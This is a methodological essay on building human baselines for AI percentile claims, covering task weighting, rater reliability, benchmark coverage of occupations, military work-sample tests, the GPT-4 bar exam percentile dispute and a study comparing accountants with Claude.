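| Analyse probable outcomes of cases | 10% | 4 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Present evidence in court | 10% | 5 | 50 | 5 | 4 |
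| Supervise legal assistants | 10% | 3 | 30 | 3 | 4 |

The products add up to 400, so there is one test task for every 10 points. Weighting by time alone is better for estimating how much of a lawyer's working day the AI could handle. Multiplying by importance shifts the test towards tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. However, it treats a rating of 4 as worth exactly twice a 2, and the survey respondents never agreed to use the scale that way.

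An activity's share of the test tasks can differ from its weight in the score. Three supervision tasks are too few to show whether anyone is good at supervising, so the study could run nine and count each at a third of its normal weight, which keeps supervision at 7.5% of the total score.

Each row then needs real cases. "Legal documents" includes wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts, so a study that tested only contracts would measure something narrower. Researchers could ask a random sample of firms, companies and public offices what their lawyers worked on in a randomly chosen week, and draw cases from that work. Asking lawyers to send in good examples would bring back the selection effect in OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks.

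Researchers tend to argue about weights more than their effect on the results justifies. Suppose an AI completes 90% of the drafting, interpreting and outcome tasks but only 30% of the advising, court and supervision tasks. Its overall success rate is 63% with the weights in the table, 66% with time alone and 60% if every row counts equally. If the researchers drop advising, court and supervision because they are hard to simulate, the rate rises to 90%. Gan also reports that equal, importance-based and frequency-based weights gave essentially the same occupation scores across all of O*NET. Researchers with a limited budget should probably spend it on covering the tasks that are hard to simulate rather than on refining the weights.

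### Errors in the ratings

Job holders disagree about their jobs more than employers expect. Dierdorff and Wilson combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Reliability here means how well ratings capture real differences between tasks, such as drafting being more important than filing. Average agreement between raters was 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general activities such as "supervising the work of others".

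Those averages flatter a small survey, because many of the studies used large groups of raters or long lists. When Dierdorff and Wilson adjusted the task figures to a list of 100 items, reliability fell to 0.31 with five raters and 0.57 with 25. By the averaging formula in the previous section, reaching 0.9 would take about 170. It also matters who does the rating:

| Who rates the 100 tasks | 5 raters | 25 raters |
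|---|---|---|
| Job holders | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Supervisors, trainers and managers | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Professional job analysts | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The figures for analysts come from only ten estimates, and the analysts' shared training may teach them to agree. With 25 raters, importance ratings reached 0.70, but ratings of time spent reached only 0.45. This is a problem for the lawyers' plan, which relies mostly on time spent. Diaries or billing records would be a better source where they exist.

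*Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings* compared ratings of tasks, responsibilities, knowledge, skills and traits by 47,137 job holders in over 300 occupations. Job holders agreed less when the thing they rated was less specific and less visible. A study should therefore build its weights from tasks rather than qualities like "attention to detail".

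Agreement among raters can also mislead. Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, list 16 ways ratings can go wrong, drawn mostly from research on other kinds of judgement, but do not measure how large each one is in job analysis. Several of them raise agreement while lowering accuracy. For example, if a committee has to reach a unanimous view, junior members may go along with senior ones, which makes the ratings look reliable.

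Another of the 16 is impression management. People who think a survey will affect their pay or decide whose job is cut have a reason to make their work sound more demanding. The effect on a sampling plan depends on whether they inflate every task or only some. If every lawyer rates every task 5, importance has no effect and the plan matches the time-only column, which moves three of the 40 test tasks. Selective inflation does more harm. If lawyers rate court work highly because it is prestigious, it would take up more of the test, even though many of them seldom do it. In a survey for an AI study, workers who fear replacement might also stress whatever they believe AI can't do.

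Some disagreement reflects real differences in the work rather than error. Morgeson and Campion cite research that found pronounced and apparently real differences between people with the same job title, especially in surveys that ask about time spent. Suppose half of all lawyers spend 20% of their time in court and the other half never go. The average is 10%, as in the table, and the plan's five court tasks are too few for the first group and irrelevant to the second. A percentile among "lawyers" on this test would compare everyone with an average job that nobody holds. Adding raters can't fix that, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise. Researchers can write separate plans for litigators and for lawyers who never litigate, and state a percentile for each.

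### Work that falls between the tasks

A list of tasks may be accurate and still miss much of the job. A lawyer also decides which client to call first, chases a colleague for a missing document, and notices that a clause in a lease conflicts with something the client said earlier. Tests tend to omit this work because they present each task as a fully defined assignment with all the necessary materials. An AI could do every assignment better than most lawyers and still be a poor lawyer if it were bad at working out which assignments needed doing.

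*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents BusinessCaseBench, a benchmark of 615 questions about 238 business school cases. The model gets the full case and one question in a single prompt. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not measure iterative clarification, information gathering, active negotiation or formal accountability.

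Defenders of task lists can reply that choosing and coordinating tasks are also work, which analysts can list and sample. The lawyers' list already includes supervising assistants, and as Gan points out, O*NET has ratings for monitoring, coaching, consultation and checking information against standards. If setting priorities takes a lawyer half an hour a day, an inventory can include it, and a study can test it with an inbox of twelve requests and enough time for only five. Reports of critical incidents can help identify coordination work, because people remember when it fails.

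That reply is convincing for choosing and coordinating, which take up identifiable time, but weaker for context. Remembering what a client said in March affects how well a lawyer does everything else but takes up no separate block of time, so adding "carry context" to the list would achieve nothing. Instead, several of the test tasks have to concern the same client, with later ones depending on facts that came up earlier.

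For the 40-task plan, this could mean ten clients with four linked tasks each. Linking makes estimates less precise, because results on tasks that share a client tend to rise and fall together. Patel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between the difficulty of questions from the same case. If linked legal tasks behaved similarly, the clustering formula from the previous section implies that 40 of them would give about the same precision as 24 separate tasks (40/1.66). The study would need around 66 linked tasks to match the precision of 40 separate ones. Linking still seems worthwhile for any claim about a whole occupation, as opposed to a set of assignments.

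### How much of each job the benchmarks cover

Most AI benchmarks don't start from a job analysis, but researchers have begun to compare existing ones with O*NET. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, and matched a large sample of the tasks to O*NET. Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks, although it accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, even though people do 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks digitally. The benchmarks also concentrate on two general activities, getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark builders' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check.

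Mercor's October 2026 map gives more detail on individual jobs. Mercor counted an O*NET task as covered if a language model matched it to at least five prompts from a set of 29 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5%, and only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Those 208 have four or five covered tasks each on average, while a typical occupation has about twenty tasks in total, so most of their work tasks are uncovered. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, though the time estimates behind that figure also come from a language model.

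The benchmarks concentrate on occupations where there is more money. They include tasks from 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. Anyone estimating AI's percentile among lawyers could build on some existing tests, but for court clerks they would have to create tests from scratch.

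Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps. Its website says that it connects experts with AI developers and runs its own benchmarks, called APEX. Each gap is therefore a possible sale. Several of Mercor's choices also lower the percentages: it uses an incomplete list of benchmarks, caps how many can come from each job family, and leaves out those that leading models have already mastered. Mercor acknowledges this and calls the results provisional. The uneven pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, found a similar pattern with a longer list of benchmarks.

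Coverage is much higher under a looser definition. Wang and colleagues report that their benchmarks together cover 56.5% of work domains (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41 general activities). GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that draws on 44 occupations chosen for their economic weight, covers 58.5% of the skills with just 220 tasks. At this level, a single example of "getting information" covers that activity for every occupation in the country. A claim that a benchmark "covers" a job is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level of the hierarchy and the number of examples.

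BusinessCaseBench shows how a comparison between occupations can be distorted when a test covers few of their activities. Patel and colleagues matched its questions to O*NET's intermediate activities and averaged the scores of three models from late 2025 and early 2026. The scores are shares of points on a marking scheme, not percentiles. The models averaged 0.91 for human resources managers and 0.81 for accountants. This gap may not mean that AI is better at human resources, because the questions cover only 2 of the managers' 10 relevant activities and 5 of the accountants' 8.

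The missing activities could score anywhere from 0 to 1. If all activities are weighted equally, the models' true average could be between 0.18 and 0.98 for human resources managers and between 0.51 and 0.88 for accountants. The extremes are unlikely, but the data don't establish which occupation should rank higher. Patel and colleagues group the occupations by coverage and ask readers to take it into account, a warning that would be lost in a ranking that copied only the scores.

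### Language models that sort and score tasks

All of these comparisons use language models to match tasks with O*NET categories, because nobody could sort tens of thousands of tasks by hand. The reliability of the results depends partly on how well people agree when they do the same sorting.

Labellers don't agree very well on which work activities a conversation involves. Tomlinson and colleagues had people label the activities in 195 conversations and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but this means little when almost every label is "no", because two people who each picked three of the 332 activities at random would agree on about 98% of the labels.

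The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' check of 90 examples, which found agreement rates of 90.9% for job domains and 89.3% for skills. Reviewers sorted the model's answers into fully correct, fully incorrect, incomplete and excessive. If two reviewers each marked 90% of the answers fully correct at random, they would still agree at least 81% of the time. The reviewers were also judging answers the model had supplied, which is easier than producing their own.

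In a more demanding test, Gan had four people and a language model score the same 200 O*NET tasks from 0 to 100 on whether the worker mainly produces something or mainly judges it. The people's scores correlated at only 0.52 with each other and differed by 24 points on average. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of all four people. For each person, the model predicted the average of the other three better than that person did. A model may be better than a single human coder for this kind of scoring, though a panel of several people remains the standard.

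Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, because models with similar training can share a mistake, and adding another model would not reveal it. In another of Gan's checks, the answers of two model coders with differently framed instructions correlated at 0.99.

Deciding whether an AI completed a task is harder than deciding what kind of task it was. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a follow-up check of their completion classifier on other conversations, in which agreement (kappa) was 0.25 between people and 0.29 and 0.12 between people and the model. OpenAI also used a classifier to judge completion in its figures on research tasks, so those success rates need their own human checks, however well the tasks were sorted.

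With a fixed threshold such as Mercor's five prompts, even a low error rate can also make an untested task appear covered. If a set of benchmarks contains 5,000 prompts and the model wrongly matches one in every 1,000 to a given task, that task would get five false matches on average, enough to count as covered even if no prompt tests it. Mercor compared its model's labels with those of human experts, but only on its own APEX benchmarks.

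A study of one occupation can avoid most of this trouble. Three practising lawyers could sort 40 test tasks by hand in an afternoon, working separately so that none defers to the others. If they disagree about a task, the researchers can place it in each disputed row in turn and report how much the AI's percentile changes.

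## Work-sample tests of human workers

Once researchers know which tasks make up a job, they can turn some of them into a work-sample test, also called a hands-on test when it involves equipment. The test measures what people can do rather than what they know, and it can supply the human scores needed for a percentile claim.

In the 1980s, the US military ran one of the largest programmes of work-sample tests. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes it from the viewpoint of a scientific committee that oversaw the technical work. The results matter for AI comparisons because troops ranked quite differently on cheaper measures, such as written tests.

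### Why the military tested its own troops

In 1980, the Department of Defense told Congress that it had been misscoring its enlistment test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), since 1976. The mistake was in the norms, which convert a raw score into a standing among other people. It inflated low scores and let in about 250,000 recruits who would normally have fallen short of the minimum. The services had believed that 5% of recruits came from the lowest eligible ability category. Green and Wigdor (1991), in *Measuring Job Competency*, put the corrected figure at about 30%.

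Congress wanted to know how much worse these recruits did their jobs. Nobody knew, because the services had mostly checked the ASVAB against training grades, which came largely from other written tests. The Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project began in 1980 to find out. It cost many millions of dollars and tested more than 15,000 troops in about 30 jobs, including riflemen, radio operators and jet engine mechanics. The Army's part, called Project A, started in 1982.

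The planners defined performance as how well people can do a job, so the scores don't measure how well they do it from day to day. The planners left this out deliberately, because the ASVAB doesn't measure motivation, and because effort and discipline matter in every military job and so help little in deciding who should do which one.

### From a task list to a score sheet

Each job had 300 to 400 tasks even after analysts removed duplicates and obsolete items, but a hands-on test had room for about 15. The Navy relied mainly on experts to choose which tasks to test. For radio operators, two senior instructors and then 17 supervisors cut and merged a list of 500 tasks into 124. The Navy sent questionnaires about these to 500 radio operators, who rated how often they did each task and how complex it was, and to 500 supervisors, who rated how important it was and how often people got it wrong.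 The final test had 22 tasks.

The Marine Corps relied more on random selection. Its test for basic infantry had to fit into about four hours and cover all 13 areas of duty, such as land navigation and first aid, with 10 to 30 minutes for each depending on importance. Within each area, researchers drew subtasks at random until the time ran out, with a higher chance of selection for those that involved more kinds of behaviour. The National Research Council favoured random sampling because only random draws let researchers generalise to the whole job with a known margin of error. Most of the services' researchers preferred to pick tasks by hand. They feared that a random draw would miss something essential, or that policy makers would reject a test that didn't look like the job. The Marines' method guards fairly well against the first problem, since the test covers every area of duty.

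The services also left out parts of each job to save time and money and to keep the tests safe. The Marines dropped the digging of a fighting hole because it would have taken two-thirds of the 368 minutes needed to test one duty area in full. They were the only service to include live fire. To avoid expensive damage to jet engines, the Air Force had mechanics stand at the equipment for some tasks and explain each step, down to how many turns a bolt needed. The National Research Council was uneasy about how much of each job the tests still covered after these cuts.

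Test writers then broke each task into steps that a scorer could see and mark "go" or "no go". For the grenade launcher inspection, these included placing the launcher on safe, sliding the barrel forward and checking for ammunition. The score was the percentage of steps done correctly, and every step counted equally. A marine who failed only the ammunition check scored 90% on the ten-step inspection.

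Scorers can also judge the finished product, as they did for some tasks in Project A. This suits comparisons with AI better than scoring the worker's steps. An AI might reconcile a set of accounts correctly by a route that no accountant would take, and it would then lose points on a checklist of an accountant's steps.

Most scorers were current or former supervisors in the same line of work, and many could not resist correcting the people they were scoring. Some thought teaching servicemen the job mattered more than getting an accurate result, and the researchers had to remove them. The Marines' infantry scorers trained together for two weeks and then gave tests for six months. A daily computer report showed whether anyone was scoring more harshly or leniently than the rest, so that the site manager could step in.

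The Marines were just as strict about test conditions. Riflemen moved between 14 stations, out of sight and hearing of one another. They spent 30 minutes at each, and a printed schedule gave every man his own order. This kept them from queuing together and discussing the tests. The Army had less control at one site in Europe, where the base went on alert during tank crew testing and the quiet test site filled with equipment and soldiers awaiting orders.

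The effort spent on scoring worked, since two of the services separated the sources of error and found that it made almost no difference who did the scoring. The choice of tasks mattered far more, because people who did well on one task often did poorly on another. Riflemen's scores on a single task also changed when they repeated it, with a correlation between the two attempts of 0.73 for land navigation but only about 0.2 for one of the machine guns.

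For Navy engine-room mechanics, a test with 11 tasks and two scorers had an estimated reliability of 0.72. By the averaging formula given earlier, doubling the number of tasks would raise it to about 0.84. Researchers with a fixed budget should therefore add tasks before adding scorers, at least where the scoring is this mechanical. The same may not apply to grading legal advice, which leaves much more room for judgement.

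### Which troops took the tests

The project tested only people in their first term of enlistment who had served at least six months. The Marine Corps used headquarters records to plan a sample of 1,000 riflemen, with set numbers for each rank, level of schooling and length of service, and listed similar replacements for anyone who couldn't attend. The Army's central records were too out of date for this, so researchers drew their samples at each base. The Navy had such trouble getting access to ships that it took whoever was available.

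The National Research Council warned against choosing people by availability, because availability is often related to performance. The people a manager can spare may be a strong team that finished early, or poor performers whom nobody wanted on the main job. An AI developer who asks accounting firms to lend a few staff for a study would face the same problem.

Hands-on scores also rose with experience at every level of measured ability, so the same score would probably rank at a higher percentile among first-term troops than among everyone in the occupation.

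*Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel* (Campbell and Zook, 1991) describes how the Army's Project A chose its jobs. The Army had more than 250 entry-level occupations, and the project had the resources to study 19, which took in about 45% of recruits. To check that these covered the range of Army work, the researchers had 25 judges sort short descriptions of 111 jobs by similarity. Partly because of the results, the researchers replaced two of their first choices. In 1985 they tested 9,500 soldiers.

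Only nine of the 19 jobs had their own hands-on tests. In each test, 15 soldiers had four hours to complete 15 tasks in front of eight scorers, who read out fixed instructions and otherwise kept quiet. The same soldiers took a multiple-choice written test on those 15 tasks and 15 others. Its questions were about how to do things, included many pictures, and focused on the mistakes soldiers actually make. The written test was about as close to hands-on work as a multiple-choice test can be, so any remaining disagreement between the two tests is informative.

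### Hands-on scores against written tests and ratings

The table shows how strongly other measures correlated with hands-on scores across the jobs for which the National Research Council had results. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the two measures would rank two randomly chosen people in the same order, where a coin toss would give 50%. The formula, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

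| Measure compared with hands-on scores | Correlation (r) | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force interviews about how to do tasks | 0.54 to 0.81 | 68% to 80% |
| Written tests of job knowledge | 0.35 to 0.61 | 61% to 71% |
| Ratings of Army job performance | 0.18 to 0.28 | 56% to 59% |
| General ability score from the ASVAB | 0.10 to 0.49 | 53% to 66% |

The general ability score had a median correlation of 0.26 with job performance, or 0.38 after correction for range restriction. Congress had asked whether the enlistment test predicts how well people can do military jobs, and these results showed that it does, though only moderately. After more than three years in the job, the lowest-scoring group still performed slightly worse than the highest-scoring group did in its first year.

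Measurement error explains part of the disagreement between written and hands-on tests. For the engine-room mechanics, the correlation between the two was 0.43, and correcting for error in both tests raises it to about 0.55. That is still far from 1, so even with perfect measurement, many people would know what to do but do it badly, or do it well without knowing the written answers.

Test format also affects the gaps between groups' average scores. On average, Black service members scored 0.78 standard deviations below nonminority service members on the written job tests but only 0.36 below on the hands-on tests. The National Research Council cautioned that these data were limited. If the pattern is real, a percentile from a written test partly reflects skill at taking written tests, which current AI systems are good at.

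The correlations with ratings may also be low because supervisors rate things that the tests left out. Campbell and Zook report that supervisors seemed to judge technical skill and dependability together. Project A analyzed all its measures and found five components of performance: technical skill in the soldier's own job, general soldiering, effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and bearing. Ability tests best predicted the first two. Measures of temperament and interests added more to predictions of the other three, and sometimes predicted them best. A hands-on test can therefore rank soldiers correctly on what they can do but miss much of their overall performance.

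### Ranking people or judging competence

The National Research Council's main criticism was that the project's scores ranked people against each other but couldn't show whether any of them were good enough. The researchers wanted to know whether the ASVAB predicted performance, which requires a test that spreads out people's scores, so they tended to avoid tasks that nearly everyone would pass or fail. But Congress needed to know whether people were good enough, because it had to decide how much quality the military needed and could afford.

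Green and Wigdor describe the alternative of making the test representative of the job and interpreting scores against the job itself. If the tasks are a fair sample, someone who completes 70% of them can probably do about 70% of the work. They wanted every score to indicate what a person could do, rather than a single cutoff between competent and incompetent.

Leaving out easy tasks is much riskier when one of the test-takers is an AI, even if the test is only meant to support a percentile claim. A task that every accountant can do adds nothing to a comparison among accountants, but an AI may still fail it.

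Suppose a job has 20 equally important tasks, and all workers can do ten of them. A test built to rank people uses only the other ten. The median worker succeeds at six of these and the AI at eight, so the AI looks clearly better. But if the AI fails four of the ten easy tasks, it can do only 14 of the 20 tasks, compared with the median worker's 16. A human baseline for AI should therefore keep the easy tasks, even though they waste some of the workers' time, and report both the percentile and the share of the job completed.

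### How well work samples predict performance in the job

Employers use work samples to choose between applicants, so psychologists have often compared the scores with later job performance, usually measured by supervisor ratings. For many years the standard figure for the correlation was 0.54, from a 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter, which put work samples among the best selection methods known. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gave a correlation of 0.63 for a work sample combined with a test of general mental ability.

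Newer estimates are much lower than 0.54. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity*, pooled the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.26 with job performance, or 0.33 after correcting for error in measuring that performance. They also found many methodological problems in an influential 1974 review of work samples, and suspected that its data had contributed to the higher figure.

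Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, also estimated the validity of work samples at 0.33. They argued more broadly that psychologists had overcorrected for range restriction. The usual upward adjustment suits studies of people hired on the basis of the test itself. But many validation studies test existing staff who were hired on other grounds. Their scores have usually narrowed much less, so the same adjustment inflates the result. Removing such adjustments cut the estimate for general mental ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Work samples therefore appear much less accurate than they did before, but still predict performance at least as well as mental ability tests.

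With a correlation of 0.33, a worker who scores at the 90th percentile on a work sample is expected to perform at about the 66th percentile in the job, compared with the 76th under the old estimate. The chance that this worker is in the job's top tenth is only about 18%. These figures depend on the assumption that supervisors' ratings, corrected for random error, measure true performance. If ratings also reflect likeability or office politics, a work sample could predict the quality of someone's work better than 0.33 suggests.

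### A short test and an ordinary day

Supermarket checkouts provide a cleaner comparison, because the till records each cashier's speed and no supervisor has to judge it. In *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988), Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli used these records to measure typical performance, which is how fast cashiers worked in ordinary shifts. They measured maximum performance by having the cashiers process a standard load of groceries while trying to do their best. People show their maximum when they know someone is assessing them, accept that they should try hard, and have to keep it up only for a short time.

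Speed in the test and speed in ordinary shifts correlated at about 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones. By the formula used for the military scores, the test and the till records would rank two random new cashiers in the same order about 54% of the time, and two experienced ones about 60%. A new cashier at the 90th percentile in the test would be expected to rank at only the 57th percentile in ordinary shifts. Luck in a short test may explain some of the difference, but the fastest cashiers under observation were often not the fastest over the whole week, even though both measures counted the same simple activity.

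Work samples nearly always measure maximum performance, because people know they are being tested. The military tests did so by design. A baseline built from work samples supports claims about what workers can do when they try, but only weakly supports claims about how they perform over months of work.

AI systems have a similar gap between best and typical performance, but it comes from how they are used rather than from boredom late in a shift. A developer can run a model at the highest effort setting, with expert instructions and several attempts to choose from, while an ordinary customer types a hurried request and takes the first answer. Comparing AI's best performance with workers' typical performance, or the reverse, can produce almost any percentile.

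Suppose clerks process an average of 20 invoices an hour on an ordinary day and 26 in a test, with a standard deviation of 4 in both cases. An AI also processes 26 an hour at its best settings, but 22 as customers actually use it.

| AI's result | Clerks' results | AI's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings | Test | 50th |
| Ordinary use | Ordinary day | 69th |
| Best settings | Ordinary day | 93rd |

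The first two comparisons are both fair, but they are useful for different questions. The third is the one to avoid, and it is also the easiest to make by accident, because a developer already has its own best results and a client has records of what its staff normally do.

### Workers' tests given to AI

Existing tests for workers could be a cheap source of human baselines, because thousands of people may have taken them. Two organisations have tried using practical tests this way, but neither published the distribution of human scores needed to calculate percentiles.

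As part of its project on AI and the future of skills, the OECD asked experts to judge whether AI and robots could carry out practical tasks from vocational examinations, but no AI took the examinations. Vocational examinations also mainly certify that a trainee has reached a fixed standard, so a judgement that AI would pass gives no percentile by itself.

The OECD's later AI capability scales suggest another limit. Its five-level scale for problem solving puts structured problems like those in typical standardised tests at the lowest level. The OECD notes that human expertise depends heavily on tacit knowledge and on making sense of unstructured situations, which tests of both people and AI often omit.

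*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) compares Claude models with job applicants on a take-home test. Anthropic, which develops the models, gives the test to applicants for performance engineering, the work of making programs run faster. Applicants speed up code for a simulated chip, and the score is the number of clock cycles the program needs, so grading involves no judgement. More than 1,000 people had taken the test since early 2024. Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the original four-hour limit. Hume then made the test harder and cut the limit to two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result.

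If a model outscored all of 1,000 randomly drawn applicants, Wilks' formula would put it above the 99.7th percentile of applicants with 95% confidence. No other sample in this field is nearly that large. But the total covers both versions of the test, and the company didn't publish the spread of scores on either. If 200 people took the harder version, the bound for that version would be the 98.5th percentile.

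The reference population is also limited to applicants to one AI company, who may be better or worse than performance engineers in general. Anthropic let them use AI tools, so their scores partly reflect what earlier models could do. The test also consists of a single project, and the military found that scores on one task did not reliably predict scores on others.

Job applicants have every reason to try hard, so the comparison is between the maximum performance of people and that of the AI. But the AI may have had an advantage. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it announced that the model had scored higher than any applicant within two hours. Anthropic got that result by running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them, while each applicant submitted one solution. Nobody knows how much better applicants would have done with the best of several attempts.

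Hume has since replaced the test with unusual programming puzzles, chosen because Claude does badly at them. This makes sense for hiring, but a model's percentile on the new test would probably understate how it compares with the same applicants in everyday engineering work. This selection effect is the opposite of the one in OpenAI's delegated tasks.

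## Exam candidates and hired professionals as the comparison group

Exam candidates are a ready-made comparison group, like Anthropic's job applicants, but there are far more of them. For new tasks, researchers usually hire a few professionals instead. Either way, the result is a percentile among the candidates or recruits, which can differ greatly from the percentile among people who do the job.

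### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to become licensed lawyers. The dispute that followed was mostly about whom to compare the model with, so it is still instructive even though GPT-4 is long out of date.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 earned 297 of the 400 points on the Uniform Bar Exam. Half of the exam's points are for multiple-choice questions and half are for essays and practical writing tasks. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270. According to a footnote in the paper's first draft, GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a recent chart.

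The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, so Katz and colleagues used a chart from Illinois for February 2019. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected that February is an unusual month. Most February candidates failed in July and are trying again, and they score much lower. The middle candidate on the Illinois charts scored about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile for other groups:

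| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The two Illinois rows come from the state's own charts. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and used New York's pass rate to estimate the spread. The estimated standard deviation is about 35 points, which puts GPT-4 only 0.3 standard deviations above the average. This estimate is rough, but an error in it would change GPT-4's percentile only slightly because the score is so close to the average. A standard deviation of 25 would put GPT-4 at the 66th percentile, and one of 45 would put it at the 59th.

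The figure for people who passed comes from removing those who failed from the comparison group. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beats 62% of all first-timers, including those 31%, so it beats 31 of the remaining 69, or 45% of those who passed. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure for a score of 300 in the paper's detailed table.) The essay figure is based on the assumption that everyone with weak essays failed. Some candidates make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice scores, so the true figure is probably a few points above the 15th percentile.

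In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito replied that they stood by the 90th-percentile estimate and considered it conservative. They said they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, when students may have been better prepared. OpenAI declined to comment on Martínez's findings, according to Tech Brew (2024).

Neither argument accounts for the repeat takers. The July chart also dates from before the pandemic, so the pandemic is no reason to prefer February. If the essay marks were too harsh, GPT-4 deserved a higher score, but it would have needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile in July. That would require an average essay mark of about 4.9 out of 6, and Katz and colleagues gave it 4.2. In the abstract of their published paper, they omit the percentile and make the much more defensible claim that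 GPT-4's score, which they report, passes everywhere.

The essay marks could be too high or too low. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, agreed on them by comparing GPT-4's essays with good answers that state bars had released. Official graders follow a detailed marking guide and first practise on 30 essays without knowing who wrote them. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce that process. In their scoring, half a mark on the six-point scale is worth about 17 exam points. If GPT-4's essays deserved 3.7, its total would be 280, the 15th percentile of people who passed, while 4.7 would put it at about the 66th.

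GPT-4's score also depended on how it was prompted. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost the same as the 75.7% Katz and colleagues found. But it got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

People who have just passed the bar exam also differ from practising lawyers. They have spent months preparing for the test, while someone fifteen years into a career has probably forgotten much of what it covers. GPT-4 might have outscored most experienced lawyers who sat the exam unprepared and still have been far worse at their jobs. As Martínez points out, the exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble lawyers' daily work. Exam records do cover thousands of people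 who tried hard under the same conditions, which is more than most hired samples can provide, but they are best suited to claims about the exam itself.

### Twelve accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study with tasks much closer to a real job. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. They worked through four month-end closes, in which an accountant finalises a company's books for the month. For each close, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and fill in a table of results.

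The accountants' average score was about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. It took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude did better than the best accountant, which supports a lower bound at the 78th percentile if the 12 accountants were a random sample of some population, but it is hard to say which population that would be.

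Barton calls the participants junior accountants, which is surprising because they have a licence and over five years' experience, and many firms would call them seniors. The task writers expected a junior to score 30% and a mid-level accountant 55%. The participants' average is closer to the junior figure, but it would be circular to use their scores to decide how senior they were. Many working accountants have no licence, so the participants may be better qualified than accountants as a whole, even though many accountants have more experience.

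Barton's summary leaves out how Mercor found and paid the participants. Mercor may well have recruited from its own network of experts. People who join such a network might be unusually interested in AI and used to odd online tasks, or they might be short of regular work. The form of payment matters because a single overlooked number could ruin a score in this study, and someone on a flat fee has little reason to check everything twice.

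The tasks are simplified versions of tasks from a benchmark that Mercor built to be difficult for AI models. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports a top score of 71.5% on the full benchmark, so the simplified tasks may leave out much of what models still get wrong. Building tasks to be hard for AI would normally bias a comparison in favour of people, as with the puzzles that Anthropic now gives its job applicants, but here it may have favoured the models. The task writers added difficulty through easily missed details that built on one another, and people are more likely than current models to miss a detail in a large set of files.

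Suppose a final figure depends on ten steps, and a mistake in any of them makes it wrong. An accountant who gets each step right 95% of the time gets the final figure right 60% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 35%. An AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time gets the final figure right 99% of the time. The 63-point gap between Claude and the accountants is therefore a poor guide to how much better Claude is at any one step. The size of the gap also doesn't affect the percentile, which depends only on who scored higher. In a real office, a colleague who reviews the work would catch some of the accountant's mistakes.

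The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. Twenty attempts show that Claude is consistent on these four closes, but they provide little evidence about how it would do on others. If the four were a random sample of all such tasks, completing all four would show with 95% confidence only that Claude can complete at least 47% of such tasks (0.05^(1/4)).

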